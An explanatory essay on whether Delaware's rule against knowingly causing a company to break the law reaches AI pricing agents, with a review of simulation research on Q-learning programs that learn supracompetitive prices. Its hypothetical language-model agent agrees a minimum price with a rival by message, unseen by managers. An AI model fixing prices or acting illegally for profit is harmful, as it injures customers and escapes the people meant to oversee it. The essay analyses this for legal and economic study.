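# Profit-seeking AI agents that break the law without anyone intending it

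## The rule against knowingly breaking the law, and the agents that may escape it

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to set prices, trade securities and buy supplies, often with some version of making money as the goal. An agent that searches widely enough for ways to make money may find illegal ones. American corporate law has long forbidden those who run a company from knowingly causing it to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Because this rule depends on what a person knew, it is much less clear how it applies when an agent arrives at illegal conduct that nobody in the company knew about.

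Suppose a Delaware corporation with a board of directors runs an online shop that sells espresso machines and has one serious competitor. The company hands its pricing to an agent and instructs it only to maximise long-run profit. Nobody mentions the competitor or the law. The competitor uses a pricing agent too, and after some weeks the two agents agree by message that neither shop will sell the popular model below $400. Both shops earn more. If the shop's head of pricing had sent those messages, she would have committed price fixing, a felony under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. But she never saw them, only a weekly chart showing good profits.

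Two quite different kinds of program could be doing the pricing here. A learning agent starts with no information about the market. It posts a price, records the profit that follows, and adjusts its stored numbers so that prices which paid well in similar circumstances come up more often. Early on it picks many prices at random, because it has no other way to find out what they earn. After thousands or millions of rounds the numbers settle into a policy: given what both shops charged yesterday, charge this much today. Nothing in the program stands for a statute. A program like this also sends no messages unless somebody builds it a channel, so it would have to get to $400 by another route, for instance by answering the competitor's price cuts with cuts of its own until cutting stops paying. (Researchers have seen simple pricing programs end up with high prices in simulated markets, and whether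 such prices are illegal when the sellers never communicated is a hard question of its own.)

A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The model by itself only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. The model receives the sales figures and a goal in ordinary English, writes out some reasoning, and finishes with a command that the software carries out, such as setting a new price or sending an e-mail. The results come back as more text, and the cycle repeats. Such an agent can produce the idea of a cartel without a trial period, because its training text contains plenty about cartels. That text also includes antitrust law, and a current model will normally answer, if asked, that two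 shops may not agree on a minimum price.

A rule against knowingly breaking the law is hard to apply to a learning agent because nothing inside it resembles knowledge of the law. A language-model agent does have something much like that knowledge, so lawyers have to decide whether it counts as knowing.

### What Delaware forbids

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law treats directors and officers as fiduciaries, people who owe special duties because they manage what belongs to others. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a chapter of an open law textbook, describes two of these duties. The duty of care generally means using the care of a reasonably prudent person, and the duty of loyalty means acting in good faith and in the reasonable belief that the action serves the company and its stockholders. When somebody challenges an ordinary business decision,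 the courts start by presuming that the directors informed themselves and honestly thought they were helping the company. This presumption, called the business judgment rule, protects a board that prices its espresso machines foolishly.

A board that knowingly has the company break the law gets no such deference. A fiduciary may not knowingly cause the corporation to violate positive law, which is law made by a legislature or another public authority, as opposed to custom or morals. The rule has four elements: a fiduciary, knowledge, causation, and a violation of positive law by the corporation. Its wording comes from a handful of judicial opinions and is less consistent than one would like.

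The rule is stated most plainly in *Metro Communication Corp. BVI v. Advanced Mobilecomm Technologies* (2004), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion available on the case-law site Syfert. An investor had put about $31 million into a telecoms venture whose people allegedly bribed officials in São Paulo for permits to dig up the streets. The court wrote that nobody who owes a company fiduciary duties may run it "in an illegal fashion", however profitable the lawbreaking is expected to be. Delaware judges still repeat the sentence, most recently in June 2026. The claims each manager faced depended on when that manager learned of the bribes. Those who knew in 1998 faced claims over the misleading reports sent out that year. Those who learned only in early 1999 escaped those claims, but faced new ones for staying silent afterwards while the venture asked the investor for more money. Likewise, if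 the head of pricing opens the message log in June, her earlier ignorance doesn't excuse what she does or fails to do afterwards.

Two years later the Delaware Supreme Court, in *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006), set out what bad faith means. The case concerned an enormous severance payment to a departing president, not a crime, and the directors won. But the court also classified fiduciary misconduct by state of mind. Conduct intended to harm the company is undisputedly bad faith, while gross negligence alone is not. The court held that "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", which falls between the two, is also bad faith. One of its examples is a fiduciary who "acts with the intent to violate applicable positive law".

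The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) followed within months. Stockholders had sued fifteen present and former directors of a banking company for failing to oversee its compliance with the law. The court affirmed the dismissal and made good faith part of the duty of loyalty. As Morris James, a Delaware law firm, pointed out, directors can now be disloyal without gaining anything for themselves. To hold directors liable for poor oversight, a plaintiff must show that they "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". *Stone* is the closest thing Delaware has to a precedent for the espresso shop, because it concerned what directors owe when someone below them breaks the law without their knowledge.

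*In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011) is the case lawyers cite when the lawbreaking is deliberate. An explosion in a coal mine had killed 29 workers, and stockholders alleged that management had put production ahead of safety law. They asked the court to stop the sale of the company, arguing that the price ignored the value of their claims against the people in charge. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor (a trial judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery), let the sale go ahead but thought the claims strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. He wrote that a fiduciary cannot be loyal to a corporation by "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". A long footnote in the same court's *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024) collects this and similar statements, and is probably the best short guide to the rule.

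None of these four opinions held anybody liable for causing a company to break the law. Two dealt with pleadings or a request to halt a merger, and in the other two the directors won outright. No Delaware judge seems to doubt the principle, but courts have rarely had to apply it through to a final decision, so its limits are unclear.

To "cause" a violation under this rule, a fiduciary must know that the conduct is illegal when setting it in motion, or find out later and let it continue. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024), a law firm's note on the TransUnion decision, explains that a claim of the *Massey* type rests on an affirmative decision to act in violation of the law. The directors of the espresso company caused the price fixing in the everyday sense, since there would have been no messages if they had not chosen to install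 the agent. But choosing to install pricing software is not in itself a decision to break the law.

The seriousness of the violation also matters. In TransUnion, the Delaware Court of Chancery placed purposeful lawbreaking at the extreme end of a range of failures, and described the cases at that end as meaningful violations of laws integral to the business, as opposed to trifling or technical ones. A cartel would easily fit that description, but a slight error in an agent's disclosure notice probably would not.

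### Intent, knowledge, conscious disregard

The opinions use three phrases interchangeably, though they mean different things. Read literally, *intent to violate the law* describes almost nobody. An executive who fixes prices wants the money, and would be happy to get it legally. *Knowingly causing a violation* fits her much better, because it requires only that she be aware of what she is doing. A director can be guilty of *conscious disregard* without knowing of any particular violation, provided that he "intentionally fails to act in the face of a known duty to act", as the Delaware Supreme Court put it in *Disney*. If a lawyer has told him that someone must review the agent's messages, and he decides that no one will, he may be in conscious disregard even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

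These phrases are easier to understand alongside criminal law's standard ranking of mental states. American lawyers learn a four-level version from the Model Penal Code, a template statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962.

| Mental state | Meaning | The head of pricing | Position in Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the act or its result | Installs the agent in order to fix prices with the competitor | Bad faith |
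| Knowledge | The person is aware of the act, or practically certain of the result | Reads the messages, recognises price fixing, leaves the agent running | Bad faith |
| Recklessness | The person sees a serious risk and runs it without good reason | Has heard that such agents may collude, and launches one with no safeguards | Unsettled |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Never gives the matter a thought | At most a breach of the duty of care, and only if the negligence is gross |

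The Delaware categories and the ladder do not match on recklessness. In *Disney* the court cited a 1929 opinion about "reckless indifference to or a deliberate disregard of" the stockholders' interests as a precursor of its definition of bad faith. Delaware judges have elsewhere used the same phrase to define gross negligence, which *Disney* says is not bad faith. So a manager who sees a one-in-five chance that the agent will form a cartel, and launches it anyway, could be found either grossly negligent or in bad faith. Her best defence is that she disregarded a risk, whereas the cases refer to disregarding a duty. The obvious reply is that a person who sees a one-in-five chance of a felony also sees that she ought to do something about it. No Delaware court appears to have tested either argument in a case about an AI agent.

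Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor, argued in 2006 that good faith should be judged objectively, so that "conscious" disregard would also cover a manager who never noticed that he was neglecting his duties, if a reasonable person in the same job would have noticed. Strine, Hamermesh and colleagues (2009), in *Loyalty's Core Demand*, answered that good faith has always described the state of mind of a loyal fiduciary, and that importing tort law's reasonable person would let plaintiffs relabel a lack of effort as disloyalty. They read *Stone v. Ritter* as having ruled out Eisenberg's approach, and the later cases support them. (Strine was not a neutral observer, since he wrote both *Metro* and *Massey*.) The choice matters a great deal for AI agents. Because the subjective reading prevailed, a plaintiff has to show the state of mind of the particular directors being sued, whereas under Eisenberg's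 reading those directors would lose ignorance as a defense roughly when it became common knowledge in their trade that pricing software can collude.

### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

"She knew" can also mean either that she knew what was happening or that she knew it was illegal. Criminal law usually requires only the first. A manager who phones a competitor and fixes prices commits a crime even if she has never heard of the Sherman Act. Delaware's rule leans towards requiring both, since its wording refers to an *intent to violate law* and a *knowing violation of law*.

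The TransUnion case shows how much difference this makes. In January 2017, the credit reporting company accepted a consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers, and promised to change its advertising and billing. Its outside lawyer, a former CFPB enforcement attorney, advised that it could hold off on its compliance plan until the CFPB said it had no objection, and the general counsel relayed this advice to the board at least five times. The company waited, but the CFPB never sent that notice. In 2019, the CFPB told the company that it read the order differently and saw possible violations, including a heading in too small a font and a missing check box. Stockholders said the board had broken the law on purpose.

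The directors in that case knew the facts about as well as directors ever do, but the complaint did not show that they believed those facts amounted to a violation. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, saying that whether the lawyer's advice proved correct was "beside the point" and that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith". Massey's management also disagreed loudly with its regulators, but it did so after the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges and while the violations continued, and the court treated that attitude as evidence against it. Directors are therefore protected if they make an honest mistake about what the law is, but not if they merely prefer their own view of what it should be.

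The espresso shop's head of pricing could be ignorant in two ways. She may not know about the messages, or she may know that the two shops' prices have risen together but think, perhaps correctly, that it is lawful to watch a competitor's prices and respond to them. The second kind of ignorance is likely to be common with pricing agents, because the law on parallel high prices is so difficult that even specialists disagree about what it prohibits.

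### Why the line decides who pays

A Delaware director usually pays nothing for gross carelessness but can have to pay for knowing wrongdoing. In many other areas of law, the difference between the two affects how much a defendant pays.

The reason is section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's General Corporation Law. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that a board had been grossly negligent. *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) recounts that the decision alarmed corporate America and that the legislature responded almost at once by passing the section. It lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for breaches of the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation, and almost all companies have adopted such clauses. Under the statute, no such clause can protect anyone for a breach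 of the duty of loyalty, for acts "not in good faith", or for "intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law" (text reprinted by the law firm Stradley Ronon).

The Delaware Supreme Court relied on this structure in *Disney*, reasoning that if gross negligence automatically counted as bad faith, the exception would eliminate the statute's protection. The court found the same pattern in section 145, which allows a company to reimburse its directors for legal costs and judgments when they failed to take due care, but not when they acted in bad faith.

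Suppose the espresso company pays a $10 million antitrust fine and a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit, in which any money recovered goes to the company). If the directors were grossly careless about the agent, they owe nothing because of exculpation. But if they knew about the messages and let them continue, they may owe the whole $10 million, and the company cannot reimburse them.

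The line is a little less stark because exculpation removes only money damages and protects officers less than directors. Mintz (2022), a law firm writing about the statute's extension to officers, points out that the underlying breach remains, so a court can still order careless officers to stop. The weaker protection for officers matters more for AI agents, because officers choose and run pricing software far more often than directors do. Since 2022 a charter may exculpate certain senior officers as well, but Pearl Cohen, another law firm, notes that the protection does not extend to officers "in any action by or in the right of the corporation", which includes derivative suits. A chief executive who launched the agent with gross negligence can therefore still owe the company damages without proof that she knew anything, so knowledge makes the most difference to directors' liability.

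### Why expected profit is no defence

It isn't obvious that the rule should exist. Suppose a cartel brings the espresso company an extra $5 million but carries a ten per cent chance of a $20 million fine, for an expected gain of $3 million. A board that turned down a new product with the same figures might look timid. Directors are there to make money for stockholders, so a stockholder could fairly ask why taking the bet is disloyal.

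The courts' answer begins with how corporations were first created. According to Pollman, until the middle of the nineteenth century American legislatures created each corporation by a special act for a specified activity. A corporation therefore had only the powers the state gave it, and a state does not grant the power to break its own laws. General incorporation statutes later let founders choose nearly any business, but it still had to be lawful. Delaware's section 101(b) still allows a corporation to pursue "any lawful business or purposes". *Violations of the Law*, from H2O's open textbooks, concludes that a corporate policy of lawbreaking is *ultra vires*, or outside the company's powers.

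A fiduciary owes loyalty to a corporation that exists to seek profit by lawful means. Strine and colleagues therefore treat acting for an unlawful purpose as a breach of loyalty, even when the fiduciary gains nothing personally. The court in *Massey* called the requirement to act lawfully a statutory floor. Directors may weigh lawful options however they like, but they may not count the $3 million, because the option that produces it is unlawful. The espresso company left this requirement out of its instruction to "maximise long-run profit". Under that goal, a fine counts, if at all, as a cost to weigh against revenue.

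Stockholders cannot be relied on to police profitable crime, since they share in the profits, and nobody brings a derivative suit over a profitable scheme that stays hidden. Pollman offers a further reason for the duty to obey the law, arguing that it mainly serves to make corporate law legitimate to the public and that it works as a safety valve, letting judges respond to egregious cases. She acknowledges that virtually no claims of failed oversight have gone to trial and ended in liability, and that suits holding directors liable for breaking the law are extremely rare. She also grants that the sharp line between business risk and legal risk is debatable on social welfare grounds, since either can create value or do harm.

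That record should temper any alarm about AI agents. Directors seldom pay for corporate crimes now, so little would change in that respect if software took over. The rule does have an effect beforehand. It lets a lawyer tell a board flatly that a profitable illegal plan is not open to it, though the lawyer can give that advice only if someone proposes the plan.

### The argument that nobody is in breach

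In the espresso company no one proposed anything, and so the following argument becomes available.

1. The agent's conduct is a violation of the law.
2. The agent itself knows nothing.
3. No human in the company knew of the violation.
4. Bad faith requires knowledge.

Therefore no one is in breach of the duty of loyalty.

Part of this conclusion is already in *Stone v. Ritter*, which accepts that directors acting in good faith will sometimes fail to stop employees from committing crimes, and that the crimes alone do not make the directors disloyal. The new part concerns the staff below the board. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery decision on which *Stone* built, sales and marketing staff had bribed doctors to use the company's products. The board was not involved, but the people making the payments could know what they were doing. A prosecutor could charge them, and the company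 could fire them. If a program had done their work instead, and the argument is sound, no one would have had the guilty knowledge. There is a liability gap when this leaves a violation for which no person or body meets the law's mental requirement.

Such a gap would also give directors a reason not to monitor their software. On this argument, directors who could never approve a cartel proposed by an employee could install software that forms one, and they would be safest if no one read the logs. Pollman thinks the law's commitment to obedience should extend to fiduciaries who are wilfully ignorant or who know that their compliance efforts are inadequate. That is a proposal about how the doctrine should develop, though the phrase "conscious disregard" gives it some support.

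All four premises can be disputed, each on different grounds. Whether the conduct is a violation depends on the area of law. Messages that fix a minimum price are clearly a violation, but it is harder to say whether two learning agents break the law when they reach high prices without communicating. It is easy to accept that a table of numbers knows nothing, but harder to accept this of a program that writes, before acting, that the act is illegal. Even if such a program does know, someone would still have to explain how its knowledge could become the company's or a director's. Whether any human knew is a question of evidence, and *Metro* shows that the answer can change from one month to the next.

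The premise about bad faith is ambiguous. The humans in the story don't know about the violation, but under *Disney* and *Stone*, knowingly neglecting one's own duty can be enough for bad faith. A director who had no idea that the agent was fixing prices may still have acted in bad faith if he knew he was failing in his duty to have someone check. The argument therefore works only if nobody knew of the violation and nobody knowingly neglected a duty to look for it.

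The conclusion also covers only the duty of loyalty that directors and officers owe to their own company. A chief executive who was grossly negligent may still have breached the duty of care. The company may still owe fines to the government and damages to the people who overpaid for espresso machines under antitrust law, which has its own requirements about agreement and intent.

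## How trial-and-error pricing programs come to charge more than the competitive price

Economists have studied learning agents almost entirely in simulated markets, mostly using a single method called Q-learning. C. J. Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis for a single decision-maker in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Under certain conditions, a Q-learning program in such an environment is guaranteed to settle on the best available policy. That guarantee doesn't hold when two of these programs share a market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. No general theory predicts how they will end up behaving, so researchers run simulations to find out.

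### A table of profit estimates

A Q-learning program keeps a table in which each row is a state, meaning a situation the program may face, and each column is an action. For the espresso shop, a state could be the two shops' prices yesterday, and an action could be today's price. If each shop can choose among 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 15 actions, so the table has 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), is the program's estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging price a in state s and then choosing the price that looks best in every later round.

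After each round the program changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here Q_t(s, a) is the old entry, π_t is the profit just earned, and s′ is the state the market has moved to. The "max" term is the largest number in the row for s′ and serves as the program's current estimate of how good that state is. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit of profit earned next round. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old entry.

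Suppose the machine costs the shop 1 unit of money, both shops charged 1.78 yesterday, and today the program charges 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78. In the simulated market described below, the cut earns 0.352, compared with 0.323 for staying at 1.78. Suppose also that the table's entry for this cut was 6.30 and the largest entry in tomorrow's row is 6.10. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 6.30 + 0.15 × (0.352 + 0.95 × 6.10), or about 6.28. The entry fell even though the cut earned more today, because the table holds low values for the state the cut led to. If the entry for staying at 1.78 is above 6.28, the program will normally stay there.

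In each round the program picks the price with the largest number in the row, except that with probability ε it picks one at random. In most of this research ε shrinks as ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds so far and β is a small constant. If β is four millionths, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 per cent after a million. Each program therefore spends a long time learning from a rival whose prices are partly random, and its table stops changing only when random choices have become rare.

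### What two sellers gain by not competing

The market that much of this research uses comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers set prices at the same moment, round after round. The share of customers who buy from the first seller is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

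where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The constant μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers (with a smaller μ, they switch more readily to the cheaper one). Each unit costs 1, so a seller's profit per round is (p − 1) × q.

Raising the price earns a seller slightly more from each remaining customer but drives some customers away. In this demand formula, the two effects balance when p − 1 = μ/(1 − q), and if both sellers satisfy that condition, both charge the competitive price of 1.473. A single owner of both shops would charge more, because a customer who moves from one shop to the other is not lost. The condition becomes p − 1 = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of 1.925. But if two separate sellers charged that price, either could earn more for one round by cutting to 1.662 and taking customers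 from the other.

| Situation | Price | Share of customers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 47.1% each | 0.223 each |
| Both at the joint monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5% each | 0.337 each |
| One undercuts a rival at 1.925 | 1.662 | 62.2% | 0.412 |
| The rival that was undercut | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.201 |

If one unit of money is $200, an espresso machine that costs the shop $200 sells for about $295 under competition and $385 under joint monopoly.

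How patient must a seller be to leave the extra 0.074 alone? The textbook benchmark is the grim trigger, a rule under which both sellers charge 1.925 until one of them cuts, and then charge 1.473 for ever. Keeping to the high price is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 0.4117 once and then 0.2229 in every later round, which comes to 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

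$$\delta \ge \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues give the threshold as about 40 per cent, so the threat would stop working only if a shop that reprices daily valued tomorrow's profit at less than about two fifths of today's. At δ = 0.95, the value in most of the experiments, a single round of competitive prices would be enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable, since that round would cost the cheater about 0.109 and the cut would gain only 0.074. Sellers therefore need little patience to keep prices high in this market. The difficulty is that two sellers who never talk would have to arrive at the same arrangement, and each would have to expect the other to react.

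### Prices near monopoly, and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two programs 15 possible prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, and a memory of one round. They told neither program anything about demand or the other seller. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price for any of the 225 possible pairs of previous-round prices in 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

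They measure success by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured, where 0 is the competitive outcome and 100 per cent is joint monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average share was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent, or a profit of about 0.32 per seller per round. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Of the changes they describe in detail, letting a competitor enter and leave at random lowered the share most, but it stayed well above the competitive level.

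High prices could just mean that the programs learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues took away the conditions that collusion needs. When they removed the memory of past prices, so that no program could respond to a cut, the extra profit nearly vanished. When they lowered δ to 0.35, it fell to 16 per cent, of which up to 12 points could come from the coarseness of the price list. (It crept up again at still lower values of δ, contrary to theory, which they put down to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.)

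Calvano and colleagues then stopped the learning and forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program forced to undercut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The researchers read this as a reward-punishment strategy and called the outcome genuine tacit collusion. They never saw a grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a single cut with low prices forever. One program or the other would have cut by chance sooner or later during training, and a grim trigger would have left both stuck at low prices.

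The result also holds when programs take turns setting prices. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs do this, each seeing only the rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with high profits and with neither program able to do better against the other's policy. With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended this way. Instead, the programs undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the cycle began again, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

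### Genuine or spurious

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment strategy. High prices can also come from a failure to learn, which the literature calls spurious collusion. Suppose a program tests a low price on a day when its rival, also experimenting, has picked an even lower one. The low price earns little, so the program reduces the value it has recorded for that price. If exploration fades before the program tests the price again against a rival charging more, the recorded value stays too low, and the program never makes a profitable price cut, even though no threat of punishment deters it.

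Several studies suggest that inadequate exploration, rather than the threat of punishment, can keep prices high. In an early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), which Calvano and colleagues discuss, prices rose even more when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, conditions under which punishment cannot work. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that ignore future profit. When, after each round, the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin found high prices among Q-learning programs in a simulated energy market and also traced them to inadequate exploration.

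Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies, and that the critics had studied programs that explore mechanically. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accepted that spurious collusion occurs, even in markets where real collusion is impossible by design, and said that whether collusion is genuine or spurious depends on how, and how much, the programs explore. They still classed their 2020 result as genuine, because of the forced price cut and because the high prices depended on δ.

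That evidence now looks weaker. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and reproduced the pattern. When they forced one program to cut its price for one round, the rival lowered its price in nearly every pair, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. When they instead forced a price rise, up to the monopoly level, the rival reacted in much the same way, dropping its price to about 1.51 before both prices recovered, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. This test alone doesn't rule out a reward-punishment strategy, which may in principle respond to any departure from the usual price, but it is odd to punish a seller for moving towards the cartel price.

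They also looked at why prices come back after a disturbance. With the tables frozen, each day's two prices determine the next day's, so the market must end at fixed prices or in a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same outcome, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen prices return in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took this to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly.

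In a further test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one program's table and computed the most profitable policy against it, allowing for any sequence of prices and for the rival's reactions. On average this policy earned 17.5 per cent more than the one the other program had learned. The figure seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half their sessions were in equilibrium and that there was very little scope for exploiting the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only whether a seller at the usual prices gains by changing one price and then going back to its old policy. A seller can gain nothing from that and still profit from a longer plan that takes the rival through a series of unusual states. On this reading, the high prices survive because neither program ever tries the longer plan.

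The 17.5 per cent figure may be too high, because the main set of pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, with periodic resets that the 2020 experiment did not have. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain averaged 10.4 per cent, though five is a small sample.

The best-supported claim is that these programs reliably reach high prices and that their reactions make the crudest form of cheating unprofitable. It is doubtful that the threat of those reactions keeps prices up.

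*Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers charge a high price in every state and never punish a rival for undercutting, and other conditions under which they behave like sellers using a grim trigger strategy.

The distinction makes no difference to customers, who pay $385 either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and co-authors making this point and uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome. The distinction matters more to a regulator choosing a remedy, because making it harder for the programs to punish each other will do little if punishment was not keeping the price up.

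### Eight years of practice

Even a genuine collusive strategy would matter little in practice if it took firms too long to learn. A program that sets a price every five minutes takes about eight years to complete 850,000 rounds. The espresso shops would need more than 2,300 years if they set one price a day.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, pressed this objection, and they sharpened it in the version that *Management Science* published in 2026. By their analysis Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's own objective. The simulations also commit both competitors to the same algorithm, with the same settings and price list, starting at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperforms it. So much synchronisation, *Artificial Collusion* argues, suggests that the firms would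 need an explicit cartel agreement to set it up. If so, the argument that nobody is in breach loses its third premise, because the managers who arranged the matching software would know what they had arranged.

The usual answer is that firms can train their programs in a simulator before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested a version of this by splitting up trained pairs and matching each program with one it had not trained with. The share of extra profit dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. As the programs kept learning, it recovered much of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery at roughly 40,000 rounds. At five minutes a round, that is between four and five months, which is slow but which a firm could tolerate.

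Prices do not recover when learning is switched off. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the programs and gave them new partners, the premium over the competitive price shrank by 80 per cent, so the programs had learned almost entirely how to price with one particular partner. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which high prices did carry over to new partners when each program's only input was its own last price. A program without data on its rival's price cannot single out a price cut for punishment, so this result supports the view that high prices do not depend on punishment.

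Luo and colleagues asked whether a firm that could choose among trained programs, and choose how fast they adapt, would pick ones that collude. When the two sellers had equal costs, at least one equilibrium of this choice led to high prices for each type of algorithm they examined. Shorter interactions weakened the effect for Q-learning. Unequal costs suppressed it substantially, whereas Calvano and colleagues had found only a limited decline in their 2020 experiment. The results probably differ because neither seller in the 2020 experiment could switch to a better program.

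Firms may hardly use Q-learning, the method discussed here. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports little evidence that it is important or widespread in real pricing. Klein calls it a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm relies on it alone. Faster methods update many similar cells at once, but results for the slower table method do not necessarily apply to them.

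### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied retail prices from 2016 to 2019, when some stations adopted algorithmic pricing software. They had no list of these stations, so they inferred adoption from changes in how a station set its prices. They also corrected for possible differences between stations that adopted the software and those that didn't.

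According to Klein's summary of their 2020 draft, margins rose after adoption at stations with competitors, and by an average of 28 per cent where two competing stations had both adopted. The rise was gradual, as one would expect if the programs had to learn how to price against each other. The effect was largest when both stations adopted, which also counts against the idea that the software merely helps a station read local demand, since a single adopter would benefit from that too.

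But the study does not examine how the software works, so it cannot show whether the programs learned to charge high prices by themselves or followed a supplier's rule such as "match the nearest competitor and never start a price war". The gradual rise could also have come from managers adjusting the settings over several months as they saw what was profitable. Price data also cannot show whether people at the two stations had talked to each other. The study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, but much weaker evidence that it did so without human help.

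### Speculators who trade too little

The eight-year problem is less serious in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place in days or hours, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using learning programs as speculators with private information about an asset's value.

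Speculators can raise their joint profit by trading less. If one of them knows that an asset is underpriced and buys heavily, the price rises towards its true value and the opportunity disappears for everyone. If they all buy a little less, the price stays wrong for longer and they share a larger profit, at the expense of the people trading with them. But each is tempted to buy more than its share, just as a shop is tempted to undercut its rivals.

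Dou and colleagues describe two routes. When there is little random trading, the programs can tell from the market price whether somebody has bought too much, and they learn to respond to a suspicious price by trading aggressively for a while. This is close to what Calvano and colleagues saw in their shops. When there is a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy for this response to work, and the programs reach high profits through a bias in learning. When bad luck turns an aggressive order into a large loss, the program lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing such orders, so it never learns that the loss was a fluke. When an aggressive order gets lucky, the program keeps placing it until later results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive orders and keep cautious ones. The same market may therefore produce either genuine or spurious collusion,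 depending on how noisy it is.

### What the table holds about the law

At the end of training, a program in the 2020 experiment consists of a table of 3,375 profit estimates and a rule for picking the largest estimate in a given row. The rival is represented only in half of each row's label. No entry represents an agreement, a statute or a customer who overpaid. The argument that nobody is in breach rests on four premises, and the second, that the agent itself knows nothing, is about as secure as it could be for this kind of program.

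Punishing the program would not teach it the law either. The program could record a fine in its table only as a round of very low profit, credited to whatever price it had charged in that round. Because antitrust cases take years, this would almost certainly be the wrong price. With α at 0.15, ten further updates of that cell would erase four fifths of the effect.

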